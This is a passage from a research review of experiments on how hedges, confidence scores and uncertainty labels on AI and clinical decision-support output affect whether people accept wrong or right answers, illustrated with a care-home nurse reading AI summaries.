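People who thought they knew a topic well did no better than the rest. The models' internal probabilities held useful information about their mistakes, but little of it reached the reader. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were only 50% to 63% accurate. People who assumed that a chatbot is usually right would have done badly for that reason alone.

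In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues tested three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") and three response lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about nine words.

Readers' estimates followed the wording closely with all three models, and they also rose with the length of the explanation. Longer explanations did not help readers spot mistakes, however (AUC 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the nine-word ones). A nurse may likewise find a full paragraph about a possible infection more convincing than one line, even if the paragraph adds nothing about this resident.

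Telling a model to hedge can also lead it to make up a reason for its doubt, as happened in some of the longer hedged explanations. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the right answer was their velocity. When GPT-3.5 was told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. In a clinical summary, an invented reason could send a nurse to check the wrong thing.

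Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if wording matched model confidence. They didn't run this as a new experiment. They filtered the responses they already had, using two thresholds:

$$\text{wording kept} = \begin{cases} \text{"not sure"} & p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{"sure"} & p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.8, and the model's confidence in its answer, $p$, is 0.4. The researchers would keep only the estimates of people who happened to see the "not sure" version of that answer. About a third of the responses would remain, and together they would look like the results of an experiment in which the wording always matched the model's confidence.

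In the filtered data, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, though a gap to the models' own confidence generally remained. Some of this improvement was inevitable. Readers lower their estimates when they see "not sure", and the models' confidence is lower on wrong answers, so attaching "not sure" to low-confidence answers lowers the estimates for wrong answers. The simulation shows that readers' estimates can reflect a useful signal they are given, but not that readers examined the answers more critically.

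On the multiple-choice questions, participants could pick a different answer from the AI's, but in the filtered data their own answers were no more accurate than before. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answer was right 39% of the time.

This looks inconsistent with Kim and colleagues, whose participants did become more accurate. The difference is probably due to what people could do when they doubted the AI. Kim and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, so participants who doubted one answer could choose the other, and they could also search the web. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who doubted one option still had three others to choose from, and they were told to use only their own knowledge and the AI's response. A nurse who doubts "infection"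 has more than three alternatives, including pain, a new medicine and a slipped sensor, so a hedge is useful to her mainly if she has the time and means to find the actual cause.

### Strong, weak and unmarked wording

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how people interpret an answer with no marker compared with one that claims certainty, which neither experiment above shows. They used a trivia game about capital cities, much like the REL-A.I. game described earlier. In the first version, 25 people each saw only the opening words of 106 replies.

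People relied on the system's answer nearly 90% of the time when it opened with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's", and also when it opened with a plain phrase such as "The answer is". When the answer opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. Some people relied on answers with phrases in between, which soften a claim of confidence, and others did not.

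This supports the earlier suggestion that nurses would take "The resident has an infection" as a confident claim. As in the REL-A.I. game, the percentages are too high to apply to real use.

Three further groups of 25 played 50 rounds in which they saw whole answers and learned after each round whether they had decided well. Half of the answers were wrong, and relying on the system gained or lost a point, as in the REL-A.I. game. The groups differed only in the first 20 rounds:

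| First 20 rounds | Good decisions, first 20 rounds | Good decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers with confident wording | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with doubtful wording | 66% | 98% |

In the remaining group, the AI always sounded confident when it was right and doubtful when it was wrong, and people made good decisions in 97% of rounds. By the end, they relied on almost all the confident answers and almost none of the doubtful ones. So people can learn to use hedges very well when every hedge marks a mistake and they find out after each answer whether it was right. The care-home nurse has neither hedges that reliable nor feedback on every answer. The researchers also removed the worst-scoring fifth of players to exclude people who weren't trying, which will have made the results look better.

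Zhou and colleagues highlight that players who saw confident mistakes still made worse decisions after the system stopped making them. These players also became slightly more willing to rely on doubtful answers (9%, compared with 3% in the first version of the game), even though every doubtful answer they saw was wrong. The researchers take this as a sign that early overconfidence does lasting damage.

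I think that is plausible, but their claim that this group relied too much on confident answers in the first 20 rounds is less convincing. Those players relied on 81% of the confident answers, of which about two thirds were right. If an answer is right with probability $p$, relying on it earns on average

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

points. At $p = 2/3$ that is a third of a point, and looking the answer up earns nothing. Someone who couldn't tell which confident answers were wrong should have relied on all of them. The players did accept most of the wrong ones (73%), but the scoring made that a good bet. In a care home, where a wrong acceptance can cost far more than a right one gains, the same behaviour would be a mistake.

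Zhou and colleagues also provide evidence on why models seldom hedge. They examined a reward model, a program that learns from human choices between answers and then scores a language model's output during training. It gave openings with no marker an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. In the human choices used to train it, doubtful wording appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. The difference is small, and doubtful texts may have been worse in other ways. Still, like the fall in willingness to use Kim and colleagues' system, it suggests that people like answers less when they are hedged, even though some hedges improve their decisions.

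### Certainty scores beside the evidence

In an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims, such as one that a windmill can never produce as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false and a certainty percentage, and participants could click to open the two documents it had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or "do more research".

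One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third got no explanation. The researchers balanced the claims so that high and low certainty appeared equally often with right and wrong verdicts.

| | Used the AI's verdict |
|---|---|
| Certainty above 50% | 62.6% |
| Certainty below 50% | 46.5% |
| Verdict right | 73.4% |
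| Verdict wrong | 35.7% |

Low certainty reduced reliance by 16 points, but whether the verdict was right made more than twice as much difference. The certainty score couldn't help anyone tell right verdicts from wrong ones, so people must have used the other information they had, which was the evidence. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants said the evidence informed 67.8% of their decisions and the certainty score 31.0%.

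This is far more checking than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people had to leave the page to read a source. It is probably the most useful result here for designers of care software, since a link that opens the carer's original note beside the summary is easy to add. But the setting encouraged checking, because people had up to five minutes for each claim and no other work to do.

The explanations of uncertainty did not help. People who read them used 71.4% of the right verdicts and 32.1% of the wrong ones, compared with 72.8% and 35.5% for people who got no explanation. None of these differences was significant. But both kinds of explanation reduced checking. People opened all the documents 83% of the time without an explanation and 55% to 57% of the time with one. Some participants understandably found the reasons for uncertainty confusing. The system judged the windmill claim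 false "with 31% certainty". Anyone who read that as a probability would conclude that the claim was more likely true than false, but the score came from a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities were.

Warren and colleagues also report that people who trusted the system more followed it more often, with a correlation of 0.43, but they give a negative correlation within each of the three groups. Both results could be true only if the groups differed greatly in trust and reliance. They report no significant difference in either, so one set of figures may be wrong. I would not use these results as evidence of a link between trust and reliance.

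### Marking doubt within an answer

A summary usually makes several claims, and a reader can't tell from one hedge at the top which of them is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more detailed labels with 192 people. The design follows Kim and colleagues', with eight difficult medical questions from the same collection. The answers came from GPT-4o mini this time, and four were wrong. One group saw no label. The others saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or a red background behind individual words, darker for words the model had given a lower probability.

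More detail did not make people more careful:

| Label | Agreement with the AI | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the answer | No increase | Less confidence in their own answers |
| A score for each reasoning step | No increase | Less confidence in their own answers, and fewer web searches and visits to sources |
| Shading on each word | Increased | – |

None of the labels reliably improved accuracy. The result for the shaded words is the most surprising. Perhaps shading a few words red makes the rest of the text look checked. A word can also have a low probability because the model was choosing between synonyms. The step-by-step diagram may have felt like a check, so people saw less need for another.

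The experiment can't separate the effects of the labels' level of detail from those of their design, because each label used a different uncertainty measure and a different picture. The researchers also left the models' scores unadjusted, including high confidence in wrong answers. The experiment does show that a label can reduce checking or raise agreement, the opposite of what most designers would intend.

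It also comes closest to repeating Kim and colleagues' experiment with a later model, but it replaced the hedges with numbers and colours, so it can't confirm the result for "I'm not sure". In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians kept their own right answer 64.6% of the time when the model's was wrong. Wrong advice can therefore mislead experts too, but a comparison of doctors with and without a model can't show what a hedge would change.

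These findings apply less directly to summaries, because participants judged answers to questions and none had to decide on a patient's care from a condensed record. Warren and colleagues came closest, since some of their explanations summarised documents that participants could open. A nurse at handover has less time than those participants had, but unlike them she knows the resident.

### Lower trust, more checking or better selection

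A fall in overall agreement doesn't show how hedges affected people. People might accept fewer answers of every kind, check more, or reject more of the wrong answers while still accepting the right ones.

| Experiment | Lower trust or reliance | More checking | Better selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges | Yes | More reported web searches after hedged answers | Yes, for the group as a whole |
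| Kim and colleagues, impersonal hedges | Yes, on hedged answers | More time on hedged answers | Not established |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Yes, lower estimates | Not allowed | Better estimates in a simulation, but no better answers |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Only as a choice to look it up later | Yes, when hedges marked the mistakes |
| Warren and colleagues | Yes, at low certainty | High at every level of certainty | Yes, but the certainty score can't explain it |
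| Villavicencio and colleagues | No, and shaded words raised agreement | Less, with step-by-step scores | No reliable gain |

Kim and colleagues' result is the best evidence that hedges can help people choose which answers to accept when they don't learn the right answers as they go. People who saw first-person hedges rejected more of the wrong answers than people who saw no hedges, and accepted about as many of the right ones. When the results are averaged over hedged and unhedged answers, the accuracy the system would need to beat a web search drops from about 75% to about 57%. The analysis that separates right from wrong answers was exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

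The individual hedges seem to have worked more crudely. The first-person hedge cut agreement with right answers by 3.0 points and with wrong ones by 8.4, which looks like good selection. But over 90% of people were agreeing with the right answers, often because they had found the same answer themselves, so there was little room for a hedge to sway them. Odds allow for this better than percentages do:

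| Fall in the odds of agreeing when the answer had a hedge | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge | 30% | 29% |
| Impersonal hedge | 73% | 47% |

These figures are calculated from the published estimates, which have wide margins of error. On this scale, readers discounted right and wrong answers equally when the hedge was in the first person, and discounted right answers more when it was impersonal. One would expect this if the hedges were placed at random, because readers who discount doubtful-sounding answers can single out the mistakes only if the hedges are attached to them.

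## How accurate, frequent and specific a label must be

Suppose the care-home software produces 100 findings, of which 20 are wrong. Without labels, nurses accept 80% of the findings, right and wrong alike. When the software marks some findings as uncertain, nurses accept 45% of the marked ones and 85% of the unmarked ones, because a missing mark is slightly reassuring. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on which findings get the mark:

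| Label | Wrong findings marked (of 20) | Correct findings marked (of 80) | Errors accepted | Correct findings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16 | 16 |
| Good label | 14 | 6 | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| Random label | 4 | 16 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Warning on everything | 20 | 80 | 9 | 44 |

With the good label, for example, nurses accept 45% of the 14 marked errors (6.3) and 85% of the 6 unmarked ones (5.1), for a total of 11.4 accepted errors.

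The good label reduces both overreliance and underreliance. The random label has as many marks, but it barely reduces the number of accepted errors, and nurses reject more correct findings than they would with no label. The warning on everything prevents the most overreliance but leads nurses to reject 44 correct findings. It would still be better than no label if accepting an error did more than four times as much harm as rejecting a correct finding, but it would be better than the good label only if that ratio were above 12.

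In general, let $r$ be the share of wrong findings that get a mark and $f$ the share of correct ones. Let $a_M$ be the share of marked findings that readers accept and $a_U$ the share of unmarked ones. With $W$ wrong findings and $C$ correct ones:

$$\text{errors accepted} = W\,[\,r\,a_M + (1-r)\,a_U\,]$$

$$\text{correct findings rejected} = C\,[\,f\,(1-a_M) + (1-f)(1-a_U)\,]$$

It follows that

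$$\text{share of correct accepted} - \text{share of wrong accepted} = (r-f)(a_U-a_M)$$

The first bracket depends on how well the marks match the errors, and the second on how strongly readers react to the marks. A random label and a warning on everything both have $r = f$, so the difference is zero however strongly readers react, and printing the label in larger type can't make it useful.

If readers accept a share $a_0$ without labels, there is also a break-even point:

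$$t = \frac{a_U - a_0}{a_U - a_M} = \frac{0.85-0.80}{0.85-0.45} = 12.5\%$$

A label reduces accepted errors only if it marks more than 12.5% of the wrong findings, and it reduces rejected correct findings only if it marks fewer than 12.5% of the correct ones. The good label marks 70% of the wrong findings and 7.5% of the correct ones, so it meets both conditions. The random label marks 20% of each, so it meets only the first.

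The calculation assumes that acceptance rates stay fixed, but a nurse who discovers that 70% of marked findings are wrong may start to accept fewer of them, and one who discovers that a label is random may ignore it. It also assumes that nurses have no other way to tell which findings are correct, whereas participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could search the web.

### Hedges from an answer key and from the AI itself

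An experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* comes close to comparing a good label with a random one. The researchers asked 210 people in the UK to read recorded exchanges from a puzzle game. In each exchange, a human player described a piece, and an AI worker chose one of 24 pieces and placed it on a board the human couldn't see. Participants took the human's side and decided whether to accept the move or step in, for example by asking the AI to undo it. Each of five groups saw a different version:

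| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| Original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| Description, with the AI's own hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |

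The original messages were often vague, and some repeated the human's words. A precise description with no hedge reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, because participants could compare it with the instruction. For the same reason, "woke seven, six and eight times, usually two" gives a nurse more to check than "sleep has changed".

For the fourth group, the researchers used the answer key to put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the correct ones. People accepted 34% of the hedged wrong moves, compared with 59% of the same moves when they had only the description, a statistically significant difference. Acceptance of correct moves fell from 79% to 74%, which could be due to chance. No system in real use could place hedges this way, because it would need to know which moves were wrong.

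The last group saw hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty. As described earlier, 29 of the 42 (69%) fell on wrong moves. Compared with the description alone, these hedges had the following effects:

| Type of move | Accepted with description only | Accepted with the AI's own hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Correct, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Correct, not hedged | 69% | 72% |

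The largest change was a fall in acceptance of correct moves that carried a hedge, but this result is based on 13 moves, and the researchers did not test it separately. Acceptance fell by 18 points across all correct moves (p = .09) and also fell for hedged wrong moves (p = .22), but both falls could be due to chance. The researchers did not report a test of the small rise for wrong moves without a hedge.

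The experiment showed that the AI's own hedges worked worse than the exact ones. The gap between acceptance of correct and wrong moves was 27 points smaller with the AI's own hedges, a significant difference. The researchers also conclude that hedges like these can do more harm than good, but the evidence for that is weaker, because the group with the AI's own hedges did not do significantly worse than the group with only the description (p = .14).

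A precision of 69% is also close to what random hedging would achieve. The AI was wrong on about 64% of these moves, so about 64% of randomly placed hedges would have fallen on wrong moves. On this set of moves, the AI's stated probabilities separated right from wrong no better than chance, so the last group tested something close to a random label. If a supplier tells a care home that 69% of its software's warnings are justified, the care home needs to know how often the software is wrong before it can judge that figure.

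Newer models gave a somewhat better signal. If GPT-5.5 had hedged every move for which its uncertainty was above the median, it would have hedged 68% of its wrong moves and 41% of its correct ones. At those rates, nurses in the example with 100 findings would accept 11.6 errors, about as few as with the good label. But they would also reject 25.1 correct findings, so they would make more mistakes in total than with no label.

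The uncertainty estimates missed errors caused by look-alike pieces. When the researchers put more of these pieces on the board, all three models they tested made many more mistakes, but their stated uncertainty hardly rose. A model often gave the highest probability to one wrong piece instead of spreading its probability over the similar ones. A model that mistakes a medicine's side effect for an infection could be just as confident, so a hedge based on its uncertainty would be missing when the nurse most needed it.

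Participants found the interaction less smooth in the conditions where they made better decisions. Those who saw only the original messages, and could not tell right moves from wrong ones, rated its smoothness 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3 with exact hedges and 3.0 with a view of the board.

### Warnings that are always there

Villavicencio and colleagues point out that the major chatbots all warn users that they can make mistakes, and that people often accept wrong answers anyway. They also cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced over-trust. Both findings can hold, because a disclaimer on every answer can lower trust in general without showing which answers are wrong.

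People may also stop noticing the warning through habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. In the example, a nurse who investigated every warned finding would discover nothing wrong four times out of five and have good reason to stop. If her acceptance of warned findings drifted back from 45% to 80%, she would again accept 16 errors and reject 16 correct findings, as if there were no warning.

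Even a good label becomes less convincing as the software improves. Suppose only 2 findings in 100 are wrong, and the label still marks 70% of the wrong findings and 7.5% of the correct ones. It would mark 1.4 wrong findings and about 7.4 correct ones, so only 16% of the marks would be justified, compared with 70% before. To keep the nurses' attention, the company would need to apply the label to fewer findings, and the label would then miss more errors.

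Habituation is a reasonable prediction, but these experiments were too short to test it. Participants in both the puzzle study and Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment took about 24 minutes, whereas a nurse would see the same warning every shift for months.

### Labels on words, claims and whole answers

A more specific label could tell the nurse which part of a summary to check. As described earlier, Villavicencio and colleagues compared a single score for an answer, a score for each reasoning step and red shading on individual words. Their figures show how differently people responded:

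| Label | Agreed with the AI | Opened a source link | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 64.6% |
| Shading on each word | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |

Only two effects were statistically significant: shading words increased agreement with the answers, and step-by-step scores reduced link use. Shading raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and with wrong ones by 6 to 11 points, depending on which of the paper's two sets of estimates is used. It therefore made people accept more answers without helping them tell right from wrong. Some participants used the red words to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

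Some people seem to have relied on the step-by-step scores instead of checking the answers. Twelve of the 48 people who saw these scores said they had not verified the answers, compared with five who saw a single score and four who saw shaded words. One person explained that the AI had already summarised all the key information.

A label on a whole answer is simpler, but readers may not know what it measures. In *When Should I Trust This?*, a separate study from the windmill experiment described earlier, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "high confidence" and "85%". Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and some as how closely it followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched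 between meanings during the interview.

Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot reply each, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The reply was wrong in half of the conditions, and one wrong reply gave a starting dose five times the correct one. Most participants also saw a high or low confidence label, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the reply was right.

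| | Average rating of the reply's accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|
| High confidence label | 3.77 |
| Low confidence label | 3.62 |
| Reply correct | 3.77 |
| Reply wrong | 3.62 |

The label affected people's ratings as much as the reply's actual accuracy did, though both effects were small. Participants gave the medical replies slightly lower ratings than the others. The form of the label made little difference, and it made no significant difference to participants' trust once they learned whether the reply was right.

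Trust then fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a high confidence label and 0.41 among those who had seen a low one. The researchers conclude that confident errors reduce trust more, and suggest that labels should err on the side of caution. But trust may have fallen further after high confidence labels partly because those labels had raised it beforehand. More cautious labels would also lead people to reject more correct answers, as the 100 findings show. Participants didn't have to act on a reply and never saw a second one, so the experiment can't show how the labels would affect decisions.

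### Marking a claim and explaining the doubt

A label on a particular claim can include a reason for the doubt. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system with 18 people aged 18 to 26. Each participant had to check a long AI-written text, such as a biography, before passing it to a teammate, and could make up to five checks.

The simpler version labeled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. U-Lens instead listed the most doubtful claims in order, explained what might be wrong with each and suggested how to check it. It also marked passages that seemed to contradict each other, which a label on a single sentence can't do well. In the team's earlier interviews, for instance, one reader asked how an object observed in 1054 could have been "first detected" in 1968.

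| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on correct text (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checked items judged correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the third was not. U-Lens clearly directed people to the errors faster but did not reliably help them reach the right verdict. Nearly every item they checked with it contained an error, yet they misjudged more than a quarter of the items.

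Both versions relied on the same estimate of whether text was supported, so presentation probably explains much of the difference. Participants said that the sentence labels often marked too many sentences, and they still had to decide where to start. But U-Lens combined smaller targets, a ranking, explanations and suggested checks, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Eight of the 18 participants found the explanations too long or repetitive. The researchers also chose texts with a fair number of errors. In a text with very few errors, U-Lens would probably send people to more correct claims.

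For the care home, this suggests writing "infection: carer's guess, no temperature taken" instead of marking the whole line as 60% certain. The nurse then knows what is in doubt and what to do about it.

### What a missing label suggests

In the example with 100 findings, nurses accept 11.4 errors even with the good label, and 5.1 of these have no mark. If nurses took a missing mark as proof that someone had checked a finding, they might accept every unmarked one. The break-even point, the share of all errors the label must mark to avoid making overreliance worse, would then rise from 12.5% to 36%. With the random label, nurses would accept 17.8 errors, more than the 16 they accept without labels.

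Some U-Lens users described this effect. One said that if an error appeared in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another said that U-Lens could add to his work when he was not in a hurry, because he would also look for problems in the unmarked parts. A missing label can therefore falsely reassure one reader and create extra work for another. Mei and colleagues did not measure how many errors people missed in unmarked text.

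In the puzzle study, acceptance of wrong moves that had no hedge rose from 56% to 62% with the AI's own hedges but fell from 51% to 37% with exact hedges. Perhaps seeing exact hedges on some moves made people more careful about the rest. If so, the assumption that nurses trust unmarked findings more would be wrong for some labels, which could reduce overreliance even on errors they don't mark.

### Labels over a week of use

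Only one of these studies followed people beyond a single session. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 gig drivers in four US cities a tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. The drivers were to use it for seven days, and 33 finished. One group saw average earnings for the week, another saw them for each day, and a third saw a range from a bad week to a good one. The fourth group saw the range with more cautious wording, which described what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

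Trust depended on how accurate the estimates seemed. On the first day, drivers who thought they had earned at least as much as the tool predicted rated their trust in it about 0.4 points higher, on a scale of 1 to 5, than those who thought they had earned less. In the researchers' statistical model, this gap shrank by 0.12 points a day and disappeared by the fifth day. Drivers may have got used to estimates that were sometimes wrong, or those who disliked the errors may have left the study.

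Ranges increased trust, although Chen and colleagues had expected them to reduce it by making errors more visible. This may be because a disappointing day's earnings can still fall within a range. Daily estimates and the cautious wording "on average" made drivers more willing to rely on the tool, even when their trust was low. First-person hedges had the opposite effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but "on average" is much milder than "I'm not sure" and suits earnings that vary.

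The measure of reliance has a weakness, because the researchers counted a driver who skipped the next day's survey as relying on the tool less. The groups were also small, starting with about 13 drivers each. The drivers could compare each estimate with what they had earned that evening, feedback that the care-home nurse often lacks.

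## Clinicians and wrong advice from image readers, alerts and classifiers

Most people in those experiments were judging answers on subjects outside their own work, whereas a radiologist reading a mammogram or a doctor writing a prescription knows the subject. Long before chatbots existed, researchers began testing whether this knowledge protects clinicians from wrong advice. They used software that interprets heart tracings, marks suspicious areas on scans or warns about drugs. The software usually gives a category or alert without indicating how likely it is to be correct, so most of these studies show how clinicians treat advice that has no uncertainty label.

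### Older evidence from heart tracings and prescriptions

*Automation bias*, a systematic review (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), points out that most research finds better performance with clinical decision support, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce. Some early examples of these errors involve ECG machines, many of which print an automatic interpretation.

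An incorrect computer interpretation of an ECG can change a doctor's choice of treatment even when it doesn't change how the doctor reads the ECG. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave 105 residents (doctors in specialist training) a short case and an ECG, and asked them to interpret the ECG and choose a treatment. Some residents also saw an incorrect computer interpretation, which had no effect on how they read the ECG. But 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those who did not. Among residents who had themselves read the ECG as showing poor blood flow, the figures were 54% and 25%.

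Perhaps the printed interpretation worked as a second opinion that made residents more willing to act on their own reading. A study that recorded only their diagnoses would have shown no effect. But the experiment used a single ECG, so the effect could be much larger or smaller with another patient.

Some of these errors affect real patients. A Swedish primary care study, *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, covered 988 patients in whom ECG software had reported one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong about 89 of them (9%), and doctors left 36 of the 89 errors uncorrected. Twelve patients then received unnecessary anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause bleeding. The study relied on past records and had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the doctors would have made without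 the software.

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) tested ECG interpretation with and without suggested diagnoses. Correct suggestions raised accuracy, and incorrect ones substantially reduced it. Readers' confidence in an interpretation was a poor guide to its accuracy, so a hospital could not have found the readings affected by incorrect suggestions by asking readers which ones they doubted.

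Prescribing alerts allow a more controlled test, because researchers can decide which medicines trigger one. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software gave no alerts. For another three, it flagged the dangerous medicine, and for the last three, it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one.

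| Share of scenarios in which the student | No alerts | Correct alert | Wrong alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The first row shows omission errors and the second shows commission errors. Lyell and colleagues also report that correct alerts reduced errors by 58.8% and wrong ones increased them by 86.6%. These percentages are changes in the total number of errors, including the students' own transcription mistakes, not the share of students who made errors.

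Each alert described the supposed problem but did not indicate how likely the alert was to be right. Before starting, the students read that the alerts were "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against the built-in drug reference, which they could open directly from the alert. This general disclaimer and the linked reference did not prevent most of the errors, although the researchers did not test the same alerts without the disclaimer.

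The wrong alerts would not outweigh the benefit of the correct ones if they were rare enough. Suppose a share $q$ of cases gets correct alerts and the rest get wrong ones, and students respond as they did here. Students would miss fewer dangerous medicines than they would without alerts when

$$8.3q + 77.8(1-q) < 49.1, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > 0.41$$

They would leave out fewer safe medicines when

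$$5.3q + 64.3(1-q) < 7.4, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > 0.96$$

Software that was right in 90% of cases would prevent many dangerous prescriptions, but slightly more patients would go without a medicine they needed. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on the medicines. In one of the nine scenarios, the dangerous medicine could have killed the patient.

The study's design may have inflated the omission errors, because every wrong-alert scenario combined a missed danger with a false alarm. Some students may have dealt with the false alarm and assumed that the rest of the list was safe. Software that only missed dangers might mislead people less. Interruptions and longer cases made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that people follow alerts mainly because they are busy, though even the longest list had only eight medicines.

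### Mammograms with planted mistakes

The students had not yet qualified, so their errors may be weak evidence about specialists. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists gave each one a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system.

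The system was simulated, so the researchers controlled when it was wrong. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were incorrect.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced group did almost as well as the most experienced when the suggestions were right, but 26 percentage points worse when they were wrong. A hospital that tested its staff only with correct advice would not discover which of them could work safely without it.

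Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale. On the researchers' measure of bias, they scored 4.0 for such suggestions, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Such an error could send a healthy woman for more tests.

The opening run of correct suggestions matters for how to interpret these results. In the later set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. If the system had been that unreliable from the start, the chance of ten correct suggestions in a row would have been

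$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$$

The radiologists therefore had good reason to expect the system to perform better than it did, and the researchers then made it worse without telling them. The study tested whether people notice that a reliable system has become unreliable, which is harder than judging a system that makes mistakes from the beginning. The result is still relevant to practice, because a real system can also perform well at first and then fail on images from a new scanner.

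According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also acknowledged that they did not measure how the radiologists would have done without AI. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the others, so the drop from 79.7% to 19.8% does not precisely measure the harm the suggestions caused. But it's hard to believe that difficulty explains most of the drop, since that would mean inexperienced radiologists normally get about four in five of these images wrong.

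The interface showed the system's results with a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image that readers could turn off. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal, lists displaying the probability of each output as a possible safeguard, so the interface probably gave no confidence figure. The experiment did not test whether "60% likely to be category 4" would have misled fewer readers than "category 4".

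### When a real system misses a cancer

A smaller study used a commercial AI system's actual output, including its mistakes. According to AuntMinnie's trade news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham asked ten mammogram readers to interpret cases alone and then again six weeks later with AI. In the 60 cases analyzed, the system correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14. It wrongly marked 14 healthy cases and correctly left 6 unmarked.

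Of the 14 cancers that the system missed, readers found a median of 71% (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it. This looks like a clear case of omission errors, in which readers miss a cancer because the AI didn't mark it.

In healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, specificity (the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%, whereas a simple account of automation bias predicts a fall. The system displayed a score from 0 to 100 for each marked area and marked only areas that scored at least 10. In one healthy case, the AI marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something in that case when they worked alone, but only two did so with the AI.

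A score of 10 or 35 may have reassured readers that an area that worried them was probably harmless, in which case it was a useful uncertainty label. But the team did not compare marks with and without scores, so readers may simply have become more reluctant to call a case suspicious in the second round. That would also explain part of the fall in sensitivity.

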